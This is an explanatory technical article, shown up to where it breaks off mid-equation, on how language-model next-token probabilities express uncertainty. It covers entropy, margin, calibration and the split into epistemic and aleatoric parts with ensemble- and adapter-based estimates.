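# Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Language Model Tokens, and Whether New Reasoning Steps Are More Uncertain

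## How a language model's next-token probabilities express uncertainty

A large language model is a neural network that uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. A selection rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. These probabilities are the most direct evidence of how uncertain the model is at each step. Researchers use them to detect wrong answers, to train models to reason and, more recently, to guide automated searches for new mathematical results. They are hard to interpret because probability can be spread over many tokens either when the model has not learned what comes next (epistemic uncertainty) or when many continuations would do equally well (aleatoric uncertainty).

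The pieces of text that a model reads and writes are tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character, as Xia, Xu and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025), and a fixed vocabulary lists all of them. Vocabularies are large: Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked with one of 130,560 tokens. At each position, meaning each place in the text where a next token has to go, the network outputs one number z per vocabulary entry, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

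p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. The result is the next-token distribution. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps as a loop in which the chosen token is added to the text and the network runs again, so the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loop stops at a special end token or at a length limit.

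A separate decoding method chooses each token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different texts. Pure sampling can also produce nonsense, as in an example from University of Washington course slides where "The city of Paris is" continues with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Each of those words is very improbable, but a vocabulary has so many improbable words that sampling picks one fairly often. Nucleus sampling excludes them by drawing only from the most likely tokens that together hold, say, 90% of the probability.

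For example, a toy model with only four possible tokens might continue "She poured the coffee into a" with "cup" at probability 1/2, "mug" at 1/4, and "glass" and "bowl" at 1/8 each, at T = 1. Halving the temperature squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises "cup" to 73% and lowers "bowl" to below 5%. Doubling the temperature takes square roots before rescaling, which lowers "cup" to 37% and raises "bowl" to 18%. Lower temperatures sharpen the distribution and higher ones flatten it, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

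### Entropy, surprisal and margin

Surprisal measures how unexpected a particular token is. It is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, −log p. In base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. If "cup" has probability 1/2, "mug" 1/4 and "bowl" 1/8, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits.

Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could come next, with each weighted by its probability, H = −Σ p log p. For the coffee sentence:

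H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

That is the same entropy as an even choice among about 3.4 tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and with a vocabulary of 130,560 tokens its maximum is about 17 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats, each equal to 1.44 bits. Entropy also depends on temperature. The same four logits give 1.19 bits at T = 0.5 and 1.94 bits at T = 2, so two entropy figures are comparable only if both papers used the same temperature. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes temperature in its definition of token entropy and analyses reasoning at T = 1.

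The margin, the simplest of the three, is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. For the coffee sentence, it is 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25. A small margin means the two probabilities are close.

One might expect high entropy and a small margin to go together, and often they do, but consider a letter that begins with "Dear". Let "Sir" have a probability of 1/2, and let 512 first names share the other half evenly, at 1/1024 each. The entropy is

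H = ½ × 1 + 512 × (1/1024) × 10 = 5.5 bits

This is more than three times the entropy of the coffee sentence. Yet the margin is 0.499, about twice as large as before, and "Sir" is 512 times as likely as the next most likely token. Entropy can be high even when one token is far more likely than any other, if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many tokens.

Liu and colleagues use this case to argue against entropy as a measure of hesitation. They generated 4,000 synthetic distributions, and among those with margins between 0.3 and 0.4, entropy mostly ranged from 1.5 to 4.8 nats. Because the logits were random numbers rather than a real model's output, the exercise shows that entropy can vary widely at similar margins, but not how often it does in practice. Liu and colleagues also go a little too far in treating the next token as settled. Greedy decoding would write "Sir" every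 time, but sampling at T = 1 would write a name in half of all letters, a possibility that entropy reflects and the margin mostly does not.

The tail also makes entropy harder to measure for anyone studying a commercial model from outside. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and that an entropy computed from those is likely to be a slight underestimate. The underestimate is slight where the 20 tokens have nearly all the probability, but after "Dear" they would contribute only 0.69 of the 5.5 bits.

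Entropy and surprisal also differ in that entropy describes a position in the text, while surprisal describes the token chosen there. The term "token entropy", used in the literature, makes this easy to miss. Entropy is fixed before a token is chosen, so it doesn't depend on which token that is. *ARES* (2025), which presents a method for training models that reason about images and text, points out that the same word can therefore appear at two positions with different entropies. Wang and colleagues give the same warning.

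A likely token can appear at a position where the model is uncertain. For example, "Sir" has a surprisal of 1 bit at a position with an entropy of 5.5 bits. An unlikely token can also appear where the model is nearly certain. This happens if a model gives "Paris" 98% and "Lyon" 2% after "The capital of France is", and sampling draws "Lyon".

| Position | Entropy (bits) | Margin | Surprisal of the likeliest token (bits) | Surprisal of an unlikely token (bits) |
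|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…the coffee into a" | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1 ("cup") | 3 ("bowl") |
| "Dear" | 5.5 | 0.50 | 1 ("Sir") | 10 (any one name) |
| "The capital of France is" | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.03 ("Paris") | 5.6 ("Lyon") |

An error detector using only entropy would miss "Lyon", because entropy is low at that position. Surprisal would catch that error but would not distinguish "Sir" from "cup". Some tools therefore use several measures. *TokenScope* (2026), which helps programmers inspect models that write code, reports probability, surprisal, margin and entropy for every token. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) combines surprisal and entropy into one score, since a token can be fairly probable even when the rest of the distribution is spread over many alternatives.

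### Calibration

Calibration is the usual test of whether these probabilities can be taken at face value. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a calibrated model as one that is right as often as its confidence implies, at every confidence level. For example, of all the answers to which it gives 80%, four in five are right. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. For next-token prediction, "correct" means the token that actually followed in the text, even if the text is false. If half the forum posts in a collection repeat a myth, a model calibrated on that collection gives the myth a probability of 50%.

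Ordinary pre-training pushes a model towards calibration because it minimises the average surprisal of the tokens in the training text, and a miscalibrated model could always lower that average by correcting its probabilities. For example, if a model gives 70% to one of two possible outcomes, and that outcome happens 60% of the time, its average surprisal is 1.004 bits. Giving 60% would lower it to 0.971 bits. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that such easy improvements should not remain in base models, which have had only pre-training. They also consider the evidence strong that base models are typically calibrated on next tokens.

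Later training worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions. It sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and measured calibration error as the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy. The error averaged about 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the tuned models in their usual chat format. The smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 68% to 73% after tuning, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.04 to 0.24.

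Writing out the reasoning can also disturb calibration, sometimes by making a model unexpectedly underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. When base models reasoned step by step on grade-school arithmetic, the most common answer was almost always right but won only a weak plurality. This result concerns the calibration of whole answers, so it does not prove that the token probabilities within the reasoning are miscalibrated. But the models that write long reasoning today have mostly had the kind of training after which good calibration cannot be assumed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

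Even a perfectly calibrated probability does not show where the uncertainty comes from. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with coins. A calibrated predictor may give heads a probability of 50% because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. If one lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and both turn up equally often, then 50% is right on average and passes a calibration test. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases. Learning to recognise the biased coins would reduce it to 0.47 bits, but the fair coin's entropy would stay at 1 bit.

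A language model can give a token low probability because it is unsure of a fact or because many other words would fit. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two hypothetical sentences. In "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland", the model gives "Finland" a probability of only 5%. This is a warning sign, because there is a right answer, Sweden. In "Sweden has beautiful lakes", the model gives "lakes" the same probability, but this is not a problem because "landscapes" or "cities" would also fit. Both tokens have a surprisal of 4.3 bits, so a display that highlighted every improbable token would mark them alike.

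### Reasoning traces, model variants and AUROC

Much of the recent interest in token-level uncertainty comes from models that write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before answering. Developers commonly train such models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. The most common form of RLVR credits every token of a solution equally. Liu and colleagues object that "Let" and "=" therefore receive as much credit as the step that decides the argument. This problem prompted a search for the positions that matter, which led Wang and colleagues to the "forking tokens" at high-entropy positions.

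Separating the two sources of uncertainty takes more than one distribution. A common approach is to use an ensemble, a set of models with different training or weights that all predict the same position. Where their predictions differ, the models probably haven't learned something relevant. Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use LoRA adapters. An adapter leaves a large weight matrix frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, and training changes only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, built an ensemble from five such adapters on one eight-billion-parameter model. *TokUR* (2025) avoids this training by slightly perturbing the attention weights to make its variants.

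Most studies evaluate uncertainty scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), the shape of the uncertainty signal along a trace predicted a correct final answer with an AUROC of up to 0.807. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that inflated all its confidences by the same amount would keep its AUROC, so a badly calibrated model can still yield a useful score.

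### Missing knowledge and new ideas

Two lines of work use these tools for nearly opposite purposes. *TokUR* treats uncertainty as a sign of error, and splits each generated token's uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts to assess whole lines of reasoning. Riaz and colleagues instead use uncertainty to guide the search for discoveries. They argue that a genuine discovery lies outside what a model saw in training, so searching among high-probability continuations mostly retrieves what the model already contains. They therefore reward their model for exploring continuations on which the adapters disagree.

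Both could be right about their own tasks, but the second assumes that the positions where a model lacks knowledge are also the places where it writes something new, and this assumption needs testing. A model may lack knowledge of something that isn't new, such as the birth date of a minor poet, and a new proof may combine steps that are each quite ordinary. If the positions largely coincide, a bonus for epistemic uncertainty is a sensible way to look for discoveries, but an error detector built on the same signal will tend to flag good new ideas along with the mistakes. If they do not, the detector is less likely to flag good new ideas, but much of the search may go to gaps that a textbook could fill.

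## Two kinds of uncertainty: missing knowledge and many acceptable continuations

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, and more training data or a better model could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would remain. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the names to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, and the Latin *alea*, dice. For text, Ahdritz and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as what would survive even in infinitely large models with infinite training data. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", such a model would put most of its probability on "Sweden". After "Vänern is", it would still divide its probability among "a", "the", "located" and many other words.

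### Splitting entropy into two parts

Nobody can train an infinitely large model, so researchers rely on ensembles of variants that fit the same training data about equally well. They treat disagreement among the variants as epistemic uncertainty, because the data does not determine which variant is right, and treat any spread that all the variants share as aleatoric.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the standard decomposition. With M variants, where p_m is the next-token distribution of variant m and p̄ is the average of all M distributions:

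H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual variants, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the ensemble disagreement, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_m log(p_m / p̄), which is the average extra surprisal from predicting with p̄ when the tokens follow p_m.

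The identity holds because each divergence equals −H(p_m) − Σ p_m log p̄, and averaging the last term over the variants gives H(p̄). The disagreement is never negative, because the entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of the distributions in it. It is also the mutual information between the next token and the model's weights, which is the average number of bits one would learn about the next token by finding out which variant is right.

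The table applies this to two variants and a vocabulary of two tokens.

| Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Total (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

In the first row, both variants give the two tokens equal probability, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the second, each variant gives one token a probability of 0.99, so its entropy is only 0.99 × 0.014 + 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.08 bits, but the two variants favour different tokens. Their average is again (0.5, 0.5) and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, almost all of it epistemic. The third row has both kinds of uncertainty, which is probably the usual case in real text.

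We cannot tell from the entropy of a single network that outputs (0.5, 0.5) whether the first row or the second applies. We need further information, such as the predictions of other variants of the network. Balabanov and Linander (2024) created their variants by training LoRA adapters on one model in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*.

Even with many variants, the decomposition misses errors that all of them share. If every variant gave "Lyon" 99% after "The capital of France is", the total uncertainty would be 0.08 bits and the disagreement zero. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) adds a third term for such errors, the divergence of the averaged prediction from the true distribution. The true distribution is generally unavailable, so this term usually can't be computed, and low values of the other two terms do not show that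 a prediction is right.

### What "irreducible" depends on

A fair coin is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, because its entropy stays at 1 bit no matter how many tosses we record. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain for someone with perfect knowledge of the true distribution, but notes that measuring additional features can reduce this uncertainty. For a coin, those features would be its speed and spin as it leaves the thumb. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters* concludes that the same source of uncertainty may be aleatoric in one model of a situation and epistemic in another.

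A language model's only input is the text so far, and every added word changes that input. Adding "the largest lake in" after "Vänern is" removes most of the uncertainty about the next word without any training. Balabanov and Linander make a similar point with "The color of the sky is". A well-trained model should be fairly certain that a colour comes next but uncertain which, and they argue that better training data would not reduce this uncertainty. An earlier sentence saying that it is midnight would make the colour easier to predict. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore a property of a position in a particular text rather than of a subject such as lakes or skies.

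Many token positions involve both kinds of uncertainty. A model trained on few examples of the name "Vänern" may spread its probability across continuations that treat it as a lake, a town or a surname, and across different ways to phrase each. Ahdritz and colleagues set these mixed cases aside in their experiments and acknowledge this as a limitation.

Uncertainty about ambiguous questions is harder to classify. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", where the answer depends on the country. They cite an earlier finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, are ambiguous in this way. The uncertainty seems aleatoric because a model can't learn from training which country the user had in mind, but a chatbot can ask, and one reply may remove the uncertainty. Kirchhof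 and colleagues conclude that in a conversation, calling the uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic becomes a matter of choice, because the label depends on whether one counts the questions the chatbot could still ask.

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026) use another ambiguous question: "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" "Who" can mean a team or a player. Following a method by Hou and colleagues, they have a model write several clarified versions of the question and then sample answers to each. Suppose the "team" version always yields the New York Yankees and the "player" version always yields Yogi Berra. The arithmetic is then the same as for two variants that predict (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives 1 bit in total, all of it disagreement. Yet Walha and colleagues call this disagreement aleatoric, because it comes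 from the question, and they call the average entropy within each version epistemic. The formula only separates the uncertainty due to whatever was varied from the rest, so the two labels swap when one varies the question instead of the model.

More training text does not reduce uncertainty about a fact that is absent from all of it. Balabanov and Linander consider a model trained on text from before language models existed and asked to continue "Large language models are". Its uncertainty is epistemic by any ordinary standard, but more text from the same period would not reduce it. Young (2026) gives a proof based on this kind of case in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every training example comes from a region where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit, while the test question comes from another region, where the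 label equals the bit. However many training examples the model sees, it learns nothing about the bit. The epistemic part of its uncertainty, the mutual information, therefore stays at 1 bit, and the aleatoric part is zero. A single labelled example from the test region would reveal the bit.

Two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty therefore conflict. All the uncertainty in this example is epistemic if the term means mutual information, but none of it is if the term means uncertainty that more of the same training data would remove. For this reason, Young splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only a different source can remove. In practice, the distinction is a matter of degree. If a small fraction η of the training examples come from the missing region, the number of examples needed grows as 1/η, so a fact that appears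 in one document per billion is effectively absent from a collection of a million.

Young expects the objection that nobody holds the second definition literally, and that "reducible" just means reducible by some data. Young replies that many systems do apply the definition literally, for example by responding to high epistemic uncertainty with more data of the kind they already have. That is a fair criticism of those systems, but the objection is right about the definition as long as one says which data are obtainable.

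Balabanov and Linander's last example, "The square root of 123456789 equals", has one correct answer, which is 11111.11106 to five decimal places. They still expected a language model of early 2024 to show high aleatoric uncertainty, because its architecture might be unable to produce the digits and further training would not change that. A calculator removes this uncertainty, and so does a reasoning trace in which the model works out the root step by step before it answers.

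Balabanov and Linander give no measurement for this prompt, and the decomposition could classify the uncertainty as either aleatoric or epistemic. If every variant spreads its probability evenly over ten digits, the average entropy is 3.3 bits and the disagreement is zero, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If each variant confidently guesses a different digit, the same inability to predict the digit looks epistemic.

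Kirchhof and colleagues describe a general dispute behind this example. A straight line fitted to curved data makes errors that more data cannot remove. Some researchers call those errors aleatoric, because even the best straight line makes them. Others use the word only for what no model could predict from the given inputs, so they would call the uncertainty about the square root epistemic.

Whether uncertainty is irreducible therefore depends on what is held fixed. The examples show that the class of models, the data one can collect, the context and the computation allowed all matter. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes part of this precise by defining irreducible uncertainty as what one expects to remain after unlimited new data, given a loss function (a rule for scoring predictions), a learning method and a policy for choosing the data.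 In a reasoning trace, the context and the computation both grow with every line, so uncertainty about an answer can disappear later in the trace even though the model's weights have not changed.

### Objections to the decomposition

Wimmer and colleagues accept the formula as mathematics but doubt that its terms measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Their best-known objection is that mutual information, the epistemic term, measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. Suppose a learner knows nothing about a coin and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The total uncertainty about a flip is 1 bit, of which the formula counts only 0.28 bits as epistemic and 0.72 as aleatoric. A second learner knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails and considers both equally likely. This learner knows more about the coin but gets the maximum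 epistemic score of 1 bit.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the score is for. Learning the truth about the second coin would make every toss predictable, whereas the first coin would probably stay quite random even after one had learned its exact bias. Mutual information therefore ranks the two learners correctly as a measure of how much better one could predict the next token, but not as a measure of how little a model knows about a subject. Kirchhof and colleagues use almost the same example to show that published definitions contradict each other. The second learner's epistemic uncertainty is maximal if one measures disagreement, and close to minimal if one counts the hypotheses that are still possible. A third group of researchers measures distance from the training data, which the example does not specify.

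A more serious objection in practice is that the aleatoric term, the average entropy of the variants, is only their current estimate of the true randomness and changes with what they have learned. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available examples. In three out of four cases, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew, although the images were no clearer. The estimate had evidently included some uncertainty that came from missing knowledge. When they shrank the images to about 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low.

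Bickford Smith and colleagues use theory and small simulations to reach a similar conclusion, that with limited data, mutual information can be a poor estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite a benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. At the upper end, the two scores rank the examples almost identically, so separating them gains very little. Much of this evidence comes from image classification, so it does not show how well the terms separate on text. Still, anyone who reports an epistemic score for tokens should check that it isn't effectively the same as total entropy.

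Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty is the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They argue that before any learning, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, the aleatoric part would then be zero, even when the process is noisy. The difference between total and epistemic uncertainty would therefore be at best a lower bound on the true randomness.

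When a belief spreads out more widely around the same average, mutual information cannot fall. The total uncertainty stays the same, and the average entropy can only go down because entropy is a concave function. Wimmer and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken in one of their criticisms, that mutual information can fail to rise in this case. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats this claim. The example Wimmer and colleagues give moves the average probability from 0.70 to 0.50, so it does not keep the average fixed.

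### Variance instead of entropy

Mutual information also depends on where the variants' probabilities lie as well as how far apart they are. If two variants give a token 40% and 60%, their disagreement is 0.03 bits. If they give it 79% and 99%, the gap is the same but the disagreement is 0.09 bits. Wimmer and colleagues consider this another flaw, and a decomposition based on variance avoids it. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, derives it from the law of total variance, where Y is the outcome and θ stands for the model's weights:

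Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

The first term on the right is the average variance within a single variant, and the second is the variance of the variants' mean predictions. They play the aleatoric and epistemic roles. Tokens have no numerical value, so the formula needs a yes-or-no outcome for each one: did this token come next or not? Sale and colleagues developed this approach, which *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) presents. For one token with probability p_m under variant m and average probability p̄:

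p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(1 − p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m (p_m − p̄)²

For the variants that give a token probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, this is 0.25 = 0.0099 + 0.2401, so the epistemic share is 96%, close to the 92% from entropy. The pairs at 40% and 60% and at 79% and 99% now get the same epistemic score, 0.01.

*An Isotropic Approach* adopts the variance version and states that it avoids the violations found in mutual information, including the failure to be highest under complete ignorance. The last claim is wrong, at least for the coin. The learner who knows nothing gets an epistemic variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, which is still lower than the 0.25 for the learner who knows that the coin has two identical sides.

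The two versions also treat rare tokens differently. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) approximates mutual information by dividing the variance of each class's probability by its average probability, then summing over classes. With tokens as the classes, a given variance counts fifty times as much for a token with an average probability of 1% as for one at 50%. Most tokens in a vocabulary have very low probability at any position, so the entropy version can pick up disagreement about an unusual name or term that the variance version would almost ignore, but it can equally pick up noise in those rare tokens.

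Another measure compares the variants with each other instead of with their average. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) takes the expected divergence between two randomly drawn variants as the epistemic part. For the variants at 0.99 and 0.01, this gives about 3.2 bits instead of 0.92, and it would grow without limit as those probabilities approached 1 and 0.

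### Replies from the defenders

Alamri and colleagues see no contradiction among these measures. They derive the uncertainty terms from a loss function. Logarithmic loss, the surprisal that language models minimise in pre-training, leads to entropy and mutual information, while squared loss leads to variance. The results differ because logarithmic loss depends on ratios between probabilities and squared loss depends on differences. In the example with equal gaps, the probability of the token *not* appearing changes by a factor of 21 between 79% and 99%, from 21% to 1%, but by a factor of only 1.5 between 40% and 60%.

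This is a good answer to the complaint that there are too many measures. It also gives a reason to prefer the entropy version for next-token prediction, where the training loss is already logarithmic. It is a weaker answer to the objection about the aleatoric term, because a correctly derived quantity can still be a bad estimate when the variants have learned little.

Others defend the decomposition as useful. Bickford Smith and colleagues want to replace the aleatoric–epistemic view because they consider it too simple to cover all the quantities researchers attach to it. Yet they report that choosing new training examples by mutual information worked better than choosing them by total entropy. In their view, mutual information tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the model's weights more closely than it tracks the eventual fall in uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues also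 accept that the two terms are still useful in training and in choosing data, if authors define them. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and co-authors went further in 2026 by defending the dichotomy itself, blaming its problems on the limits of current mathematical frameworks.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the decomposition "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data", and the hard cases support that description. A convention can still be informative if one keeps it fixed, because one can then compare disagreement between positions using the same variants, contexts and computation. A figure such as 0.3 bits of epistemic uncertainty means little without the set-up that produced it.

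### Different words with the same meaning

Everything so far counts different tokens as different outcomes, even when they lead to the same statement. Walha and colleagues give the example of a model that produces both "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". If the two wordings are equally likely, the first position has an entropy of about 1 bit, but none of this uncertainty is about the fact. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures uncertainty over meanings instead. The method samples several complete answers, uses a second model to group those that mean the same, and calculates the entropy over the groups. Both sentences about Paris fall into one group, so their semantic entropy is zero. However, two answers are either in the same group or not, so the method can't represent degrees of similarity, such as those between "extremely high",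 "somewhat high" and "moderate" temperatures. Walha and colleagues use a graded measure of similarity instead.

Differences in wording can enter either term of the token-level decomposition. If every variant starts with "France" half the time and "Paris" half the time, the spread correctly counts as aleatoric. But if one variant starts with "France" 90% of the time and another only 10%, their disagreement of 0.53 bits counts as missing knowledge, even though they differ only in style. Semantic entropy would avoid that error, but it scores whole answers, so it cannot show at which position the uncertainty arose. It also measures total uncertainty, so it would be high for the World Series question, which has two answers with different meanings, even if the model knew both.

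## Estimating epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among model variants

Once a researcher has several variants of a model, measuring how much they disagree about each token takes only a little arithmetic:

1. Make K variants of the model.
2. Take one fixed text, such as an answer the model has already written, and run it through every variant. Each variant outputs its own next-token distribution at each position.
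3. At each position, average the K distributions and calculate the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
4. Subtract the average of the K individual entropies. What remains is the ensemble disagreement, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

All the variants have to process the same text. If each generated its own answer, the answers would soon differ, and the variants would no longer be predicting the next token from the same context.

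*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three model variants and three possible tokens. Each variant gives a different token a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. Averaged across the variants, every token has a probability of one third, and the entropy of this averaged distribution is 1.58 bits. Each variant's own entropy is 0.16 bits, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 1.42 bits.

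That is close to the maximum disagreement possible with three variants. With K variants, the average contains 1/K of each variant's distribution, so no variant can give a token more than K times its average probability. Each variant's divergence from the average is therefore at most log K, and so is the disagreement. The limit is 1 bit for two variants, 2.32 bits for five and 6.64 bits for a hundred.

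This limit matters because total entropy can be far higher. Suppose a model hasn't learned which of 1,024 surnames comes next, and each variant confidently predicts one at random. Unlimited variants would show 10 bits of disagreement, but five can show at most 2.32. Small ensembles also tend to underestimate mild disagreement. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, correct for this by multiplying by K/(K − 1), which doubles the figure for two variants. The correction works when variants make similar predictions, but in the surname example it would raise 2.32 bits to only 2.9.

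### From full ensembles to adapters

Xiao and Wang used deep ensembles, training the whole network several times from different random starting weights. They tested four kinds of image-captioning model and checked the captions for hallucinations, such as objects not in the picture. Epistemic uncertainty had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.36 with hallucination, and aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation of 0.13 to 0.30. The epistemic correlation was higher for all four models, though a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variance.

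These were small networks by today's standards. For large language models, researchers turned to ensembles of LoRA adapters. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that these keep much of the accuracy and calibration benefit of deep ensembles while using a fraction of the computing resources. Balabanov and Linander trained five adapters on the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B. Each adapter had 3.4 million trainable parameters, about 0.05% of the model's size.

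Five variants is still a common choice. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) trains five adapters with different random seeds, but it compares whole responses instead of tokens. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) trains each of its five adapters on a different random resample of the training data. Riaz and colleagues found that adapters trained together on the same data soon became almost identical, so some source of variety like these is necessary.

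Other methods put a probability distribution over the adapter's weights and draw variants from it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes two such methods. BLoB learns the mean and covariance of the weights during fine-tuning, while Training-Free Bayesianization adds a distribution to an already trained adapter.

### Dropout, loss and entropy

Dropout produces model variants without extra training by switching off a random part of the network on each pass. Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025), in *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, ran 100 passes with a dropout rate of 10% on Gemma, Llama and Phi models. They compared the two uncertainty estimates with the model's loss (the surprisal of the token that actually came next) and entropy, token by token, on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses.

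The epistemic estimate correlated more strongly with loss than with entropy, and the aleatoric estimate correlated more strongly with entropy than with loss. The aleatoric result is not very surprising, because that estimate is an average of entropies from slightly damaged copies of the same model. The epistemic result is more interesting, because the disagreement calculation never uses the token that came next. However, it does not show that disagreement predicts loss better than entropy does, because it does not compare how strongly each correlates with loss.

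Liu, Benjamin and Zador use this result to justify treating high loss as a sign of high epistemic uncertainty, since computing the loss takes one pass per text and dropout may take hundreds. Using loss this way seems risky for individual tokens. In the earlier example, any particular first name after "Dear" has a surprisal of 10 bits, even if the model knows everything about letters.

They tested the shortcut by fine-tuning models on only the 25% of tokens with the highest loss. This improved performance on the kind of task in the training data but worsened it on others. Adding a second objective, which kept the remaining predictions close to those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model, largely fixed the problem. They also report that epistemic uncertainty was high early in training at structural tokens, such as the marker that ends a turn, and later at content such as arithmetic. A high epistemic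 estimate may therefore mean only that the model has not yet learned a formatting convention.

### TokUR: noise in the attention weights

*TokUR*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, needs neither extra training nor dropout. It makes variants by adding random noise to the weights of a finished model. For each chosen weight matrix W₀, it first computes a singular value decomposition, which breaks the matrix into directions ranked by how strongly it acts along them. It takes the top eight output directions, U′, and adds noise along them:

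W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

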